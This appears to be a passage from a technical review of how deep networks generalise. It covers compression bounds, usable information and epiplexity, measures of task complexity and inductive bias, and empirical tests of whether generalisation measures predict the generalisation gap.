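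Lotfi and colleagues' main evidence that their bounds help explain generalisation is that the bounds change as they should when the data change. They compared a convolutional network, which is designed for images, with a fully connected network. Both had 500,000 parameters. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network was more compressible and had the better bound. It lost this advantage when they shuffled the pixels, which destroys the structure that convolutions exploit. When they shuffled the labels, both networks had an error bound of 100%, whatever the size of the subspace.

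They also tested whether the randomness of small batches is necessary. On CIFAR-10, the best bound was 74.7% with stochastic gradient descent and 75.3% when each step used the whole dataset. So neither compressibility nor the resulting guarantee depended on that randomness.

Zhou and colleagues proved that a training method that overfits must produce networks with high entropy, which therefore cannot have short descriptions on average. When they removed weights from networks trained on CIFAR-10, the networks trained with more random labels lost training accuracy sooner. This supports the link between memorisation and long descriptions, but it does not show that every network that generalises has a short description. Lotfi and colleagues do not claim this either, and Livni's convex problems are a counterexample to the related idea that good generalisation requires the weights to contain little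 information about the training set.

The bounds also do not explain why training finds compressible networks. Two networks with the same training loss and code length receive the same guarantee, however they were found. A bias towards simple functions is one possible reason, but the proofs do not assume it. The shape of the training curve is evidence that a model contains little information, but Finzi and colleagues accept that their theory does not explain why the curve has that shape.

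## Measuring how much a bounded learner can extract from data

The guarantees so far apply to trained networks. Other measures describe the data by how much a learner with limited computation can extract from them.

Mutual information is unsuitable for measuring how much a bounded learner can extract from data, because it ignores how much computation the extraction takes. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because anyone with unlimited computation could decrypt them and read the plans. But a learner without the key can use almost none of that information in a feasible time.

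### Usable information

Xu and colleagues define V-information, or usable information, for a chosen family V of predictors, such as linear models or networks of a given size. Each predictor f gives a probability to every possible label y, either with or without the input x. The definitions are

H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f(y|x)]

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

where H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss without the input. V-information is therefore the number of bits by which the input reduces the lowest loss that the family can reach. If V contains every possible function, it equals the mutual information.

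Suppose X is two fair coin flips and Y records whether exactly one of them is heads. The flips determine Y, so I(X;Y) is 1 bit. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, and here it can do no better than predict a probability of 50% in every case, so the V-information for this model is zero. If we add the product of the two flips as a third input, the V-information rises to 1 bit.

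The product cannot add mutual information, because of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that a feature like this makes existing information more usable without creating any. Decryption does the same for the intercepted messages. V-information also depends on direction. If a function is easy to compute but hard to invert, its input holds a lot of usable information about its output, while the output holds little usable information about the input.

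*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure for single examples, which can be negative. If a model gives the correct label a probability of 50% without the input and 25% with it, the value for that example is −1 bit.

V-information is easier to estimate than mutual information when the family of predictors is simple. Xu and colleagues' formula shows that, for linear predictors whose inputs, targets and weights all have length at most 1, an estimate from a million examples is within 0.05 bits of the true value with 95% probability. This holds for any number of input dimensions. The general error bound includes the family's Rademacher complexity, so it is vacuous for networks that can fit random labels.

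The family may also contain predictors that are infeasible to find. For example, the parity of 30 bits has 1 bit of V-information for small ReLU networks, but gradient descent fails to learn it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) objects that V-information limits only the time a predictor takes to run, not the time it takes to find. The paper adds that V-information measures how predictable the data are, not how much a model has to learn to predict them.

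### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Their alternative is based on the shortest two-part code under a compute limit. They consider every program P that can calculate the probability of a dataset, and generate random datasets, within T steps. P* is the program that minimises

|P| + E[−log₂ P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and X is the whole dataset, not a single example. The two parts of the minimum have separate names:

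- **Epiplexity**, S_T(X) = |P*|, is the length of the model. It measures the structure that the learner can extract.
- **Time-bounded entropy**, H_T(X) = E[−log₂ P*(X)], is the code length of the data under that model. It measures what remains unpredictable.

The table compares four kinds of data, each a million bits long.

| Data | Entropy | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin flips | 1 million bits | About 1 million bits | Negligible |
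| 0101… or 1010…, equally likely | 1 bit | A few bits | Negligible |
| Pseudorandom bits from a random 256-bit seed | At most 256 bits | About 1 million bits | Negligible |
| Natural text | Unknown | Large | Large, but a small share of the total |

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long output that no efficient program can tell apart from coin flips. An efficient learner therefore cannot predict the output, and its best model is the uniform distribution, which a very short program can specify. Storing the seed in the program would not help, because the code length is an average over all seeds. Finzi and colleagues proved these results assuming that secure generators exist.

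The proof that data with high epiplexity exist is much weaker. Under a similar cryptographic assumption, it shows only that epiplexity can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the data's length, which is about 20 for a million bits. The evidence that natural data have far more epiplexity comes from experiments.

### Estimating epiplexity

Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues search over trained neural networks:

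1. Choose the size of the dataset, M tokens, and a compute budget T. Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and running it on the dataset takes another 2NM.
2. Train networks of many sizes on data from the same source. Record the loss on each batch before the network trains on it.
3. For each network and each amount of training, measure the area under the loss curve above the final loss. This is the prequential regret, which estimates the length of the model.
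4. Add M times the loss per token on held-out data.
5. Among the combinations with 6ND + 2NM ≤ T, choose the one with the shortest total. The area is the estimated epiplexity, and the rest is the estimated time-bounded entropy.

For example, suppose two networks are trained on a dataset of a billion tokens (the figures here are invented). The small one has an area of 20 million bits and a final loss of 1.00 bits per token, for a total of 1,020 million bits. The large one has an area of 60 million bits and a final loss of 0.95 bits per token, for a total of 1,010 million. The estimated epiplexity is 60 million bits if the budget allows both networks, because the large one has the lower total, and 20 million if it allows only the small one.

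This prequential estimate is heuristic, because the regret can overestimate or underestimate the length of the model, and a program of the estimated length may not run within the budget. Requential coding avoids both problems by providing an actual code with a known running time, but it is usually 2 to 10 times slower to compute. In Finzi and colleagues' comparison, the prequential estimates were typically several times larger than the requential ones, but the two methods ranked similar datasets in much the same way.

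Both methods' estimates depend on the architecture and on tuning. The experiments mainly use transformers trained with Adam, and another kind of program might give a shorter total code with a different split between structure and randomness. A poorly chosen learning rate can also slow the fall in loss and enlarge the area, so inefficient training can look like structure in the data. Finzi and colleagues tuned the learning rate on small models and transferred it to larger ones. They expect the remaining errors to affect the size of the estimates more than the ranking of datasets whose estimates are far apart.

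### Structure from deterministic rules

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps, and used requential coding to estimate the epiplexity of 100 million tokens of output.

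| Rule | Behaviour | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Falls quickly, then levels off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | Hardly falls | Close to the maximum | Close to zero |
| 54 | Complex, partly predictable | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

Under rule 15, each cell becomes the opposite of its left neighbour, so after 48 steps the pattern has only moved sideways. In all three cases the initial row determines the final row, so the final row has zero entropy once the initial row is known. Ordinary information theory gives the three datasets the same value, although a transformer can learn a lot from only one of them.

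Epiplexity depends on the compute budget as well as the data. In another experiment, with rule 54 and 64 steps, some networks predicted the final row directly, while others predicted every fourth row leading up to it. At small budgets, direct prediction gave the shorter total code, and epiplexity rose with compute. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step networks gave the shorter code, and the estimated epiplexity dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues suggest that these networks had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly, which takes more computation but has a shorter description.

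How much a learner can extract from data also depends on what it already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) argues that a risk model can learn a great deal from a deterministic simulator of market crises, but that the epiplexity of the simulator's output can collapse if the model also receives the simulator's code.

A learner may need to learn more structure than the program that generated the data contains. Finzi and colleagues generated sequences of 512 symbols from random tables of transition probabilities, and showed the model all, part or none of each table. The generator only had to read the table, but a model that saw part of it also had to infer the missing entries from the sequence. Epiplexity was highest when the model saw part of the table.

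### The order of a chess game

Entropy does not depend on the order in which a learner receives the parts of an example, but epiplexity can. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers with 1 million to 160 million parameters on records of online chess games. One version of the data listed each game's moves and then its final position, while the other put the final position first.

A model that sees the moves first can work out the final position by following the rules, while one that sees the position first has to infer which moves could have led there. With little compute, the two versions gave similar results. With more compute, the position-first version had both higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, so it was harder to predict but the model learned more from it.

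To test whether the extra structure was useful elsewhere, they fine-tuned models with 10 million parameters on 50,000 examples of each of two new tasks. The two orderings gave similar accuracy on hard chess puzzles, but the position-first model was clearly more accurate at sorting positions into nine classes by which side was ahead and by how much. This supports the idea that structure can transfer, but it is a single comparison, on a task that depends on understanding positions.

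### Text, images and video

Finzi and colleagues also compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images, with a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess. Images had the most total information but the lowest epiplexity. More than 99% of their information was random, such as the exact brightness of each pixel.

For larger datasets, they used published scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as models and datasets grow. In these laws, the part of the loss that depends on the number of training tokens D is (D₀/D)^β, where D₀ and β are constants for each kind of data. If compute is unlimited, the prequential estimate for a dataset of M tokens approaches

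S = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × M^(1−β)

in nats. Converted to bits, their constants give the following values for a trillion tokens:

| Data | Epiplexity (billion bits) | Share of total information |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 90 | 3.3% |
| Images, 32 × 32 learned codes | 14 | 0.3% |
| Video, learned codes | 7 | 0.4% |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 5 | 0.2% |

Finzi and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why training on text improves performance on such a wide range of other tasks. But the amount of data in a token varies, so part of the gap between text and images depends on how researchers divide the data into tokens. For example, replacing pixels with learned codes nearly triples the figure for images.

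They also re-examined an algorithm that chooses training data for language models by favouring sources on which the loss is falling fastest. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 125 billion tokens, did better on downstream tasks with this method than with ordinary sampling, and its data had higher estimated epiplexity. A rapid fall in loss tends to enlarge the area under the curve, so the higher estimate is unsurprising. The better performance is more informative, but it does not show that higher epiplexity caused the improvement.

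Epiplexity measures the amount of structure regardless of its content, so high epiplexity does not guarantee better generalisation to a specific task, as Finzi and colleagues state. For example, a model could learn a great deal from chess games and still be useless at translation.

### The information complexity of a task

Other measures assess how difficult a particular task is. Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019), in *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance*, start from the shortest two-part code for a dataset's labels:

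C = min over p of [L(p) + K(p)]

where L(p) is the code length of the labels under predictor p, and K(p) is the predictor's Kolmogorov complexity. The predictor has to label each input separately, so it cannot take missing information from the rest of the dataset.

Suppose 50,000 images belong to ten equally common classes, and a rule of 1,000 bits predicts every label. The complexity C is then about 1,000 bits. If the labels are random, C is about 166,000 bits, although there is nothing to learn. Achille and colleagues describe random labels as a complex memorisation task but a trivial learning task.

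Learning can be distinguished from memorisation by how quickly the lowest possible loss, L(p), falls as the limit on the predictor's length, K(p), rises. With random labels, each extra bit in the predictor reduces the loss by at most one bit. With the rule, 1,000 bits in the predictor reduce the loss by 166,000 bits. Once the predictor contains all the shared structure, further bits can only memorise individual labels, each reducing the loss by one bit. The predictor's length at that point measures the structure in the task, much like epiplexity but with no limit on computation. Labels from a pseudorandom function with a short key would therefore count as simple, although no feasible learner could predict them.

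For neural networks, they replace K(p), which is not computable, with the KL divergence D(Q‖P) between a distribution Q over the trained weights and a fixed prior P, as in the variational code. They multiply this term by a factor β and find how large β can become before the network stops fitting the labels. In their experiments, networks could fit simple datasets such as MNIST at a higher β than CIFAR-100. Random labels had the worst trade-off, and the limit on β was about the same for 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 of them. The measure therefore depends more on the structure of the dataset than on its size.

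Achille and colleagues also define the distance from one task to another as the extra information the weights need to solve both tasks rather than only the first. This distance is asymmetric. For example, moving from CIFAR-100 to MNIST takes less new information than the reverse. A short distance does not guarantee that training will succeed. In one experiment they cite, networks trained on slightly blurred images could not be fine-tuned successfully on sharp versions of the same images.

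### The inductive bias a task requires

A learner's inductive bias is everything besides the training data that favours some functions over others, such as its architecture and training method. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, measure how much of it a task requires:

bias = −log₂ P(error on new data ≤ ε, given that the function fits the training data)

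The probability is over functions drawn from a chosen hypothesis space. If one in 1,024 of the functions that fit the training data also generalises, the task requires 10 bits of information that the data do not supply. Achille and colleagues instead measure the information that the model takes from the data.

The result depends heavily on the hypothesis space. In Mingard and colleagues' system with seven yes-or-no inputs, 2⁶⁴ functions fit the 64 training examples, and only one of them is also right on the other 64. Exact generalisation therefore requires 64 bits if all functions are equally likely, but 1 bit if they come from a network whose training finds the correct function half the time.

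For real tasks, Boopathy and colleagues estimated an upper bound using a very broad space of functions, restricted mainly by how rapidly a function can vary. The bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the inputs vary, and reaches about 10⁴¹ bits for ImageNet, far more than any network could store. A short program can identify a tiny region of the space, so a designer does not have to write 10⁴¹ bits of code.

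Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, replaced the bound with a direct estimate. They sampled functions fitted to the training data, measured their errors on test data, and fitted a curve to the distribution of errors. The curve's tail gives the probability of reaching the target error. They used two hypothesis spaces, one based on a kernel method, which predicts from similarities between inputs, and the other made up of trained, fully connected networks with nine layers.

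| Task | 2023 upper bound (bits) | Kernel space (bits) | Neural network space (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 4.4 × 10⁹ | 29 | 1 |
| MNIST | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 2,568 | 38 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.4 × 10³² | 2,670 | 327 |
| Omniglot (new characters from one example each) | 1.8 × 10¹⁴⁵ | 2,857 | 1,926 |

The tasks are in the same order in every column, but the sizes are not comparable. The pendulum task also differed somewhat between the two studies. A requirement of 327 bits means that fewer than one in 10⁹⁸ sampled networks would reach the target error. No experiment could find such a network by sampling, so the estimate depends entirely on the shape of the fitted curve.

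The same method can estimate how much bias an existing model provides by using that model's error as the target. On CIFAR-10, it gives 7 bits for DenseNet and zero for AlexNet. Under Boopathy and colleagues' interpretation, the zero means that random members of the network space do better than AlexNet. This is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' results, in which AlexNet was far more accurate on new CIFAR-10 images than fully connected networks.

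## Testing whether a measure predicts generalisation

Most of the measures so far come with a theory that links them to generalisation. To test such a link, researchers train many networks and check whether those with a higher value of the measure also have a larger generalisation gap:

1. Choose several training settings, such as depth, learning rate and weight decay. Train a network for every combination of their values.
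2. Stop every network at the same training loss.
3. Compute the measure for each network without using test data. Then use test data to find the generalisation gap.
4. Calculate how well the measure and the gap agree across all the networks.
5. Repeat the comparison among networks that differ in only one setting.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) explains why step 2 matters. If every network trains for the same number of iterations, some fit the training data more closely than others, and the training loss alone can then predict the generalisation gap. Step 5 matters because one setting can change both the measure and the gap, even if neither affects the other.

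### Three correlations that can disagree

Suppose that five networks have the following values, which are invented:

| Network | Measure | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 1 |
| E | 20 | 20 |

Three common statistics describe how well the two columns agree. Each runs from −1 to 1.

- **Pearson correlation** measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Here it is 0.96, because network E lies so far from the others.
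- **Spearman correlation** is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Here it is 0.
- **Kendall correlation** is the share of pairs that the measure puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. The four pairs that include E are right and the other six are wrong, so it is −0.2.

Conversely, if the gap always rises with the measure but along a steep curve, both rank correlations are 1 and the Pearson correlation is lower. Kendall correlation is the easiest to interpret when choosing between two networks. If there are no ties, a value of 0.6 means that the measure orders 80% of pairs correctly.

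### The first large comparison

Jiang and colleagues trained 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven settings with three possible values each: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. Repeats and a second dataset, SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. They stopped training each network when its loss reached 0.01, then compared how well 40 measures predicted generalisation.

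For each setting, the 2,187 networks form 729 groups of three whose members differ only in that setting. Jiang and colleagues calculated the Kendall correlation within each group, then averaged over the groups and the seven settings. A measure that reflected only a network's depth and was otherwise random would have a correlation of 0.36 across all the networks but only 0.11 in this controlled average.

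| Measure | All networks | Controlled average | Only depth varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.91 |
| VC dimension bound | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.91 |
| Spectral norm bound | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.91 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| True gap plus noise | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

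The number of parameters and the VC dimension bound correlated negatively with the generalisation gap, because both grow with depth and deeper networks had smaller gaps. The spectral norm bound, which depends on how much each layer can stretch its input, did even worse. Sharpness predicted the gap best. It is high if a small change to the weights, relative to their size, can raise the training error to 10%.

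The last row is a benchmark made by adding random noise of 2 percentage points to the true gap. Sharpness did slightly better than this benchmark in the controlled average. The gaps within a group of three are often so similar that the noise hides the differences between them.

Jiang and colleagues also tried to distinguish causal relationships from coincidental ones. For pairs of networks, they calculated how much it helps to know which network has the higher measure when predicting which has the larger gap, if the values of up to two settings are already known. A measure's score is the lowest result over all choices of those settings. A score of 1 is perfect, and zero means that some choice of settings accounts for the whole association. Sharpness scored 0.054 and the number of parameters scored zero.

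This test has two weaknesses as evidence of causation. It assumes that settings affect generalisation only through some measurable property of the network, and it cannot control for all seven settings at once, because then nothing would vary. It also ignores the direction of a relationship, so the spectral norm bound scored 0.036 for predictions that were consistently in the wrong direction.

### Failures that averages hide

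*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objected to the averaging. It argued that a theory that claims to explain generalisation should hold in every situation it covers, so its worst result matters more than its average.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with different learning rates, widths, depths and training set sizes. Each comparison was between two combinations of settings that differed in one respect, such as three layers against four. Ten random seeds for each combination gave 100 pairs of networks per comparison. The paper calculated how often each of 24 measures ranked a pair's generalisation gaps in the wrong order, ignoring differences in the gap too small to distinguish from noise. It evaluated more than 1.6 million rankings in total.

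Every measure had at least one comparison in which it was wrong for all the pairs. The failures were not evenly spread:

- **Training set size.** Most measures correctly fell as the training set grew. Some bounds based on the size of the weights rose instead, mainly in small, shallow networks.
- **Depth.** Many measures failed in most comparisons. One PAC-Bayes measure did well for a change from three layers to four but failed completely from four to five.
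- **Width.** Only 328 of 4,000 comparisons remained after the noise filter, because width hardly affected the gap. Earlier correlations for width may therefore have reflected mostly noise.

The worst case is a strict standard, and adding comparisons can never improve a measure's worst-case result. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore also reported the 90th percentile, and by that standard some measures were reliable over large subsets of the comparisons. Their results do not directly contradict the earlier study, because most of its networks used dropout and none of theirs did.

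A measure that fails alone may still be useful in combination with another. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) tests pairs of measures, one for sharpness and one for complexity, and checks how often generalisation gaps violate the expected order. It does this within one type of network and across networks pooled from several sources.

### A competition on hidden networks

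With a fixed set of public networks, researchers can keep adjusting a measure until it fits. A competition at the NeurIPS 2020 conference avoided this by keeping the final test networks secret. Under the rules described in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020), entrants submitted code that took a trained network and its training data and returned one number, which was supposed to be higher for networks with larger generalisation gaps.

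Entrants could download the networks for two tasks. Two more tasks determined the public leaderboard, and four hidden tasks decided the winner. The hidden tasks used photographs of flowers, pets and clothing as well as CIFAR-10. The score was a conditional mutual information like the one in the 2019 study.

A measure's success in one collection of networks did not guarantee success in another. In the competition forum post *explain the baseline behavior*, a participant who ran the organisers' sharpness baseline on the two public tasks reported scores of 0.104 and 0.005. For comparison, the true generalisation gap with 2 points of noise had scored 0.164 in the 2019 study.

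Natekar and Sharma (2020) won with a method they describe in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*. Part of the method was the Davies–Bouldin index, which divides the spread of each class's representations by the distance between classes. The index measures geometric compression, and a similar measure hardly correlated with the generalisation gap in Adilova and colleagues' dropout networks.

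Another part blended pairs of training images from the same class and counted how often the network misclassified the blends. The blends are new inputs with known labels, so they work rather like a synthetic test set. The error count may predict generalisation well for that reason, without identifying any property of the network that causes it.

The problem remains open. *Fourier fractal dimension to predict the generalization of deep neural networks* (2026) describes a significant need for measures that track the generalisation gap across architectures and datasets without validation data.

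### Information in layers, information in weights and regret

Kawaguchi and colleagues trained 540 residual networks to test the two terms in their bound: the information in a representation and the information that the encoder contains about the training set. They used every combination of three depths, three weight decays and three batch sizes, and trained 20 networks for each of the 27 combinations, using four random seeds and five subsets of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images.

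Both terms had to be estimated. For the representations, they added noise only when taking the measurement. For the weights, they fitted a Gaussian to the values the weights took late in training.

Yang and colleagues later repeated the design with prequential regret, using the same 27 combinations and the same image subsets. They divided each subset into up to 40 blocks of growing size and measured the loss on each block before training on it. The table gives the correlations with the gap in loss.

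| Measure | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| I(X;Z\|Y), average over layers | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| I(X;Z\|Y), lowest layer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Information in all the weights | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Both terms added, lowest layer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Both terms added, with several initialisations | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Prequential regret | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.68 |

Adding the two terms gives a much stronger Pearson correlation with generalisation than averaging I(X;Z|Y) over the layers, but the rank correlations for the two measures are almost equal. Kawaguchi and colleagues' claim that the combination predicts better therefore depends largely on how linear the relationship is.

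Yang and colleagues' table omits the stronger version of the combined measure, in the second-last row. Regret orders 84% of pairs correctly, compared with 83% for that version. Its lead is larger for the gap in error rate, at 84% against 78%. Yang and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and the 540 networks represent only 27 combinations of settings, so a difference of one percentage point means little.

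Yang and colleagues copied all their baseline figures from the earlier paper by Kawaguchi and colleagues. The settings and image subsets match, but the networks differ. Yang and colleagues trained theirs on a series of smaller datasets before the final stage, so these networks may have had different generalisation gaps. Yang and colleagues also say that the noise for the copied figures was chosen by an adaptive method, while Kawaguchi and colleagues say that they chose it by maximum likelihood.

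Yang and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.92 for regret and 0.25 for the information in the weights to the difficulty of estimating that information with a Gaussian. If they are right, the result shows that regret is a better predictor than this estimate, but the true information in the weights could still be a good predictor.

Yang and colleagues do not report correlations for models that differ in only one setting. A measure that mainly reflected weight decay could therefore correlate well with generalisation across the whole collection, as the depth-only measure did in 2019.

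On CIFAR-100, Yang and colleagues trained 99 networks, three for each of 33 combinations of depth, weight decay and dropout. The Pearson correlations were again about 0.9 or higher. The three underfitted networks mentioned earlier, whose training accuracy was below 25%, had negative regret and small gaps, so they are at the bottom left of the plot. Points there can raise a Pearson correlation, as network E did in the example, so the correlation should be recalculated without these three networks. The CIFAR-100 experiment had no baselines because the older estimates did not finish within 48 hours.

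### How much of regret is held-out loss?

Regret needs no separate test set, but the network predicts each block's labels before training on that block, so the code length is a sum of held-out losses. As the earlier example of 1,600 images showed, regret per label is the generalisation gap plus the excess description length per label.

A high correlation between regret and the gap is therefore partly built in. If the excess varied independently of the gap, with half the gap's standard deviation, regret would still have a Pearson correlation of 0.89 with the gap. The correlation would be lower if the excess varied more or tended to move in the opposite direction to the gap.

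Regret and the gap also both subtract the same training loss, so differences in that loss between networks could contribute to the correlation. Jiang and colleagues limited this kind of effect by stopping every network at the same loss. Yang and colleagues, following Kawaguchi and colleagues, required only a training accuracy above 85% on CIFAR-10, so the training loss could still vary.

The obvious baseline is to hold out some of the training images, train on the rest, and subtract the training loss from the validation loss on the held-out images. Yang and colleagues do not report this, although their procedure already produces something close. Their 40 blocks bring the total from 100 images to 15,000. The last block contains about 1,800 images, and the network that predicts them has trained on the other 13,200.

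A rough calculation suggests that this baseline would do well. If a network is wrong on 20% of images, measuring its error on 1,800 images has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. This noise alone would limit the Pearson correlation to about 0.95 if the gaps of different networks have a standard deviation of 3 points, or 0.90 if it is 2 points. Training on fewer images might lower the correlation slightly. So a validation loss could plausibly match the 0.92 that regret achieved, and would need much less computation. Under Yang and colleagues' schedule, computing the regret takes about six times as much training as the final network alone.

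A fair test would compare how well regret and the loss on the last block predict the gap across the same networks. If regret still helped to predict the gap among networks with similar last-block losses, the earlier part of the learning curve would contain useful information. If not, regret would predict the gap only because it includes the last-block loss, which works as an ordinary validation loss.

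### Predicting, guaranteeing and explaining

A measure can predict the generalisation gap, bound it, or explain it, but a measure that does one of these may not do the others.

Validation loss predicts generalisation very well, but it doesn't explain why a network generalises. Dziugaite and colleagues make the same point about test-set bounds, which are precise but depend on every detail of the network and the data.

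A guarantee needs a proof, and it must also rule out some outcomes. Yang and colleagues derive a limit on test errors from regret, but it is vacuous because it allows an error rate of 100% on the test images even if the regret is zero. Their proof requires a description of which examples were in the training set, as well as of the weights. For 15,000 training and 10,000 test images, specifying the training set takes about 24,300 bits. That is enough to allow for the unluckiest split, in which the network gets every test image wrong. The limit is vacuous for training and test sets of any size.

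A measure that explains generalisation must still predict it when the measure is changed and other possible causes stay fixed. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier whose error bound depends on the length of its weight vector. Multiplying all the weights by ten makes the vector ten times as long but does not change any classification. The length can therefore predict the error of classifiers trained in a particular way without causing that error.

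Regret fails a similar test, since Blier and Ollivier shortened the prequential code by switching between models, without changing the final network's accuracy. Regret records how training went, so at most it reflects a cause of good or poor generalisation, such as how much the weights store about particular examples.

Kawaguchi and colleagues partly intervened on representations by training 216 small networks to sort points on a plane into five classes while holding an estimate of I(X;Z) at about half its usual value. The Pearson correlation with the generalisation gap was 0.38 for I(X;Z|Y) and 0.41 when they added the information in the weights. But a second estimate of I(X;Z) still had a correlation of 0.37, so the constraint had not held I(X;Z) constant. Even a perfect constraint would show only whether other factors matter. To test whether I(X;Z) itself has an effect, they would have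 to set it to several levels.

To test weight compression, an experimenter could limit how many bits the weights can hold about the training set, for example by adding noise to them during training, while keeping the architecture, data and final training loss the same. If the generalisation gap rose and fell with the limit, this would be evidence of a causal effect. Noise can also affect generalisation in other ways, so the experimenter should repeat the test with a different method, such as rounding the weights or training in a random subspace. The evidence would be much stronger if the same number of bits gave about the same gap with each method.
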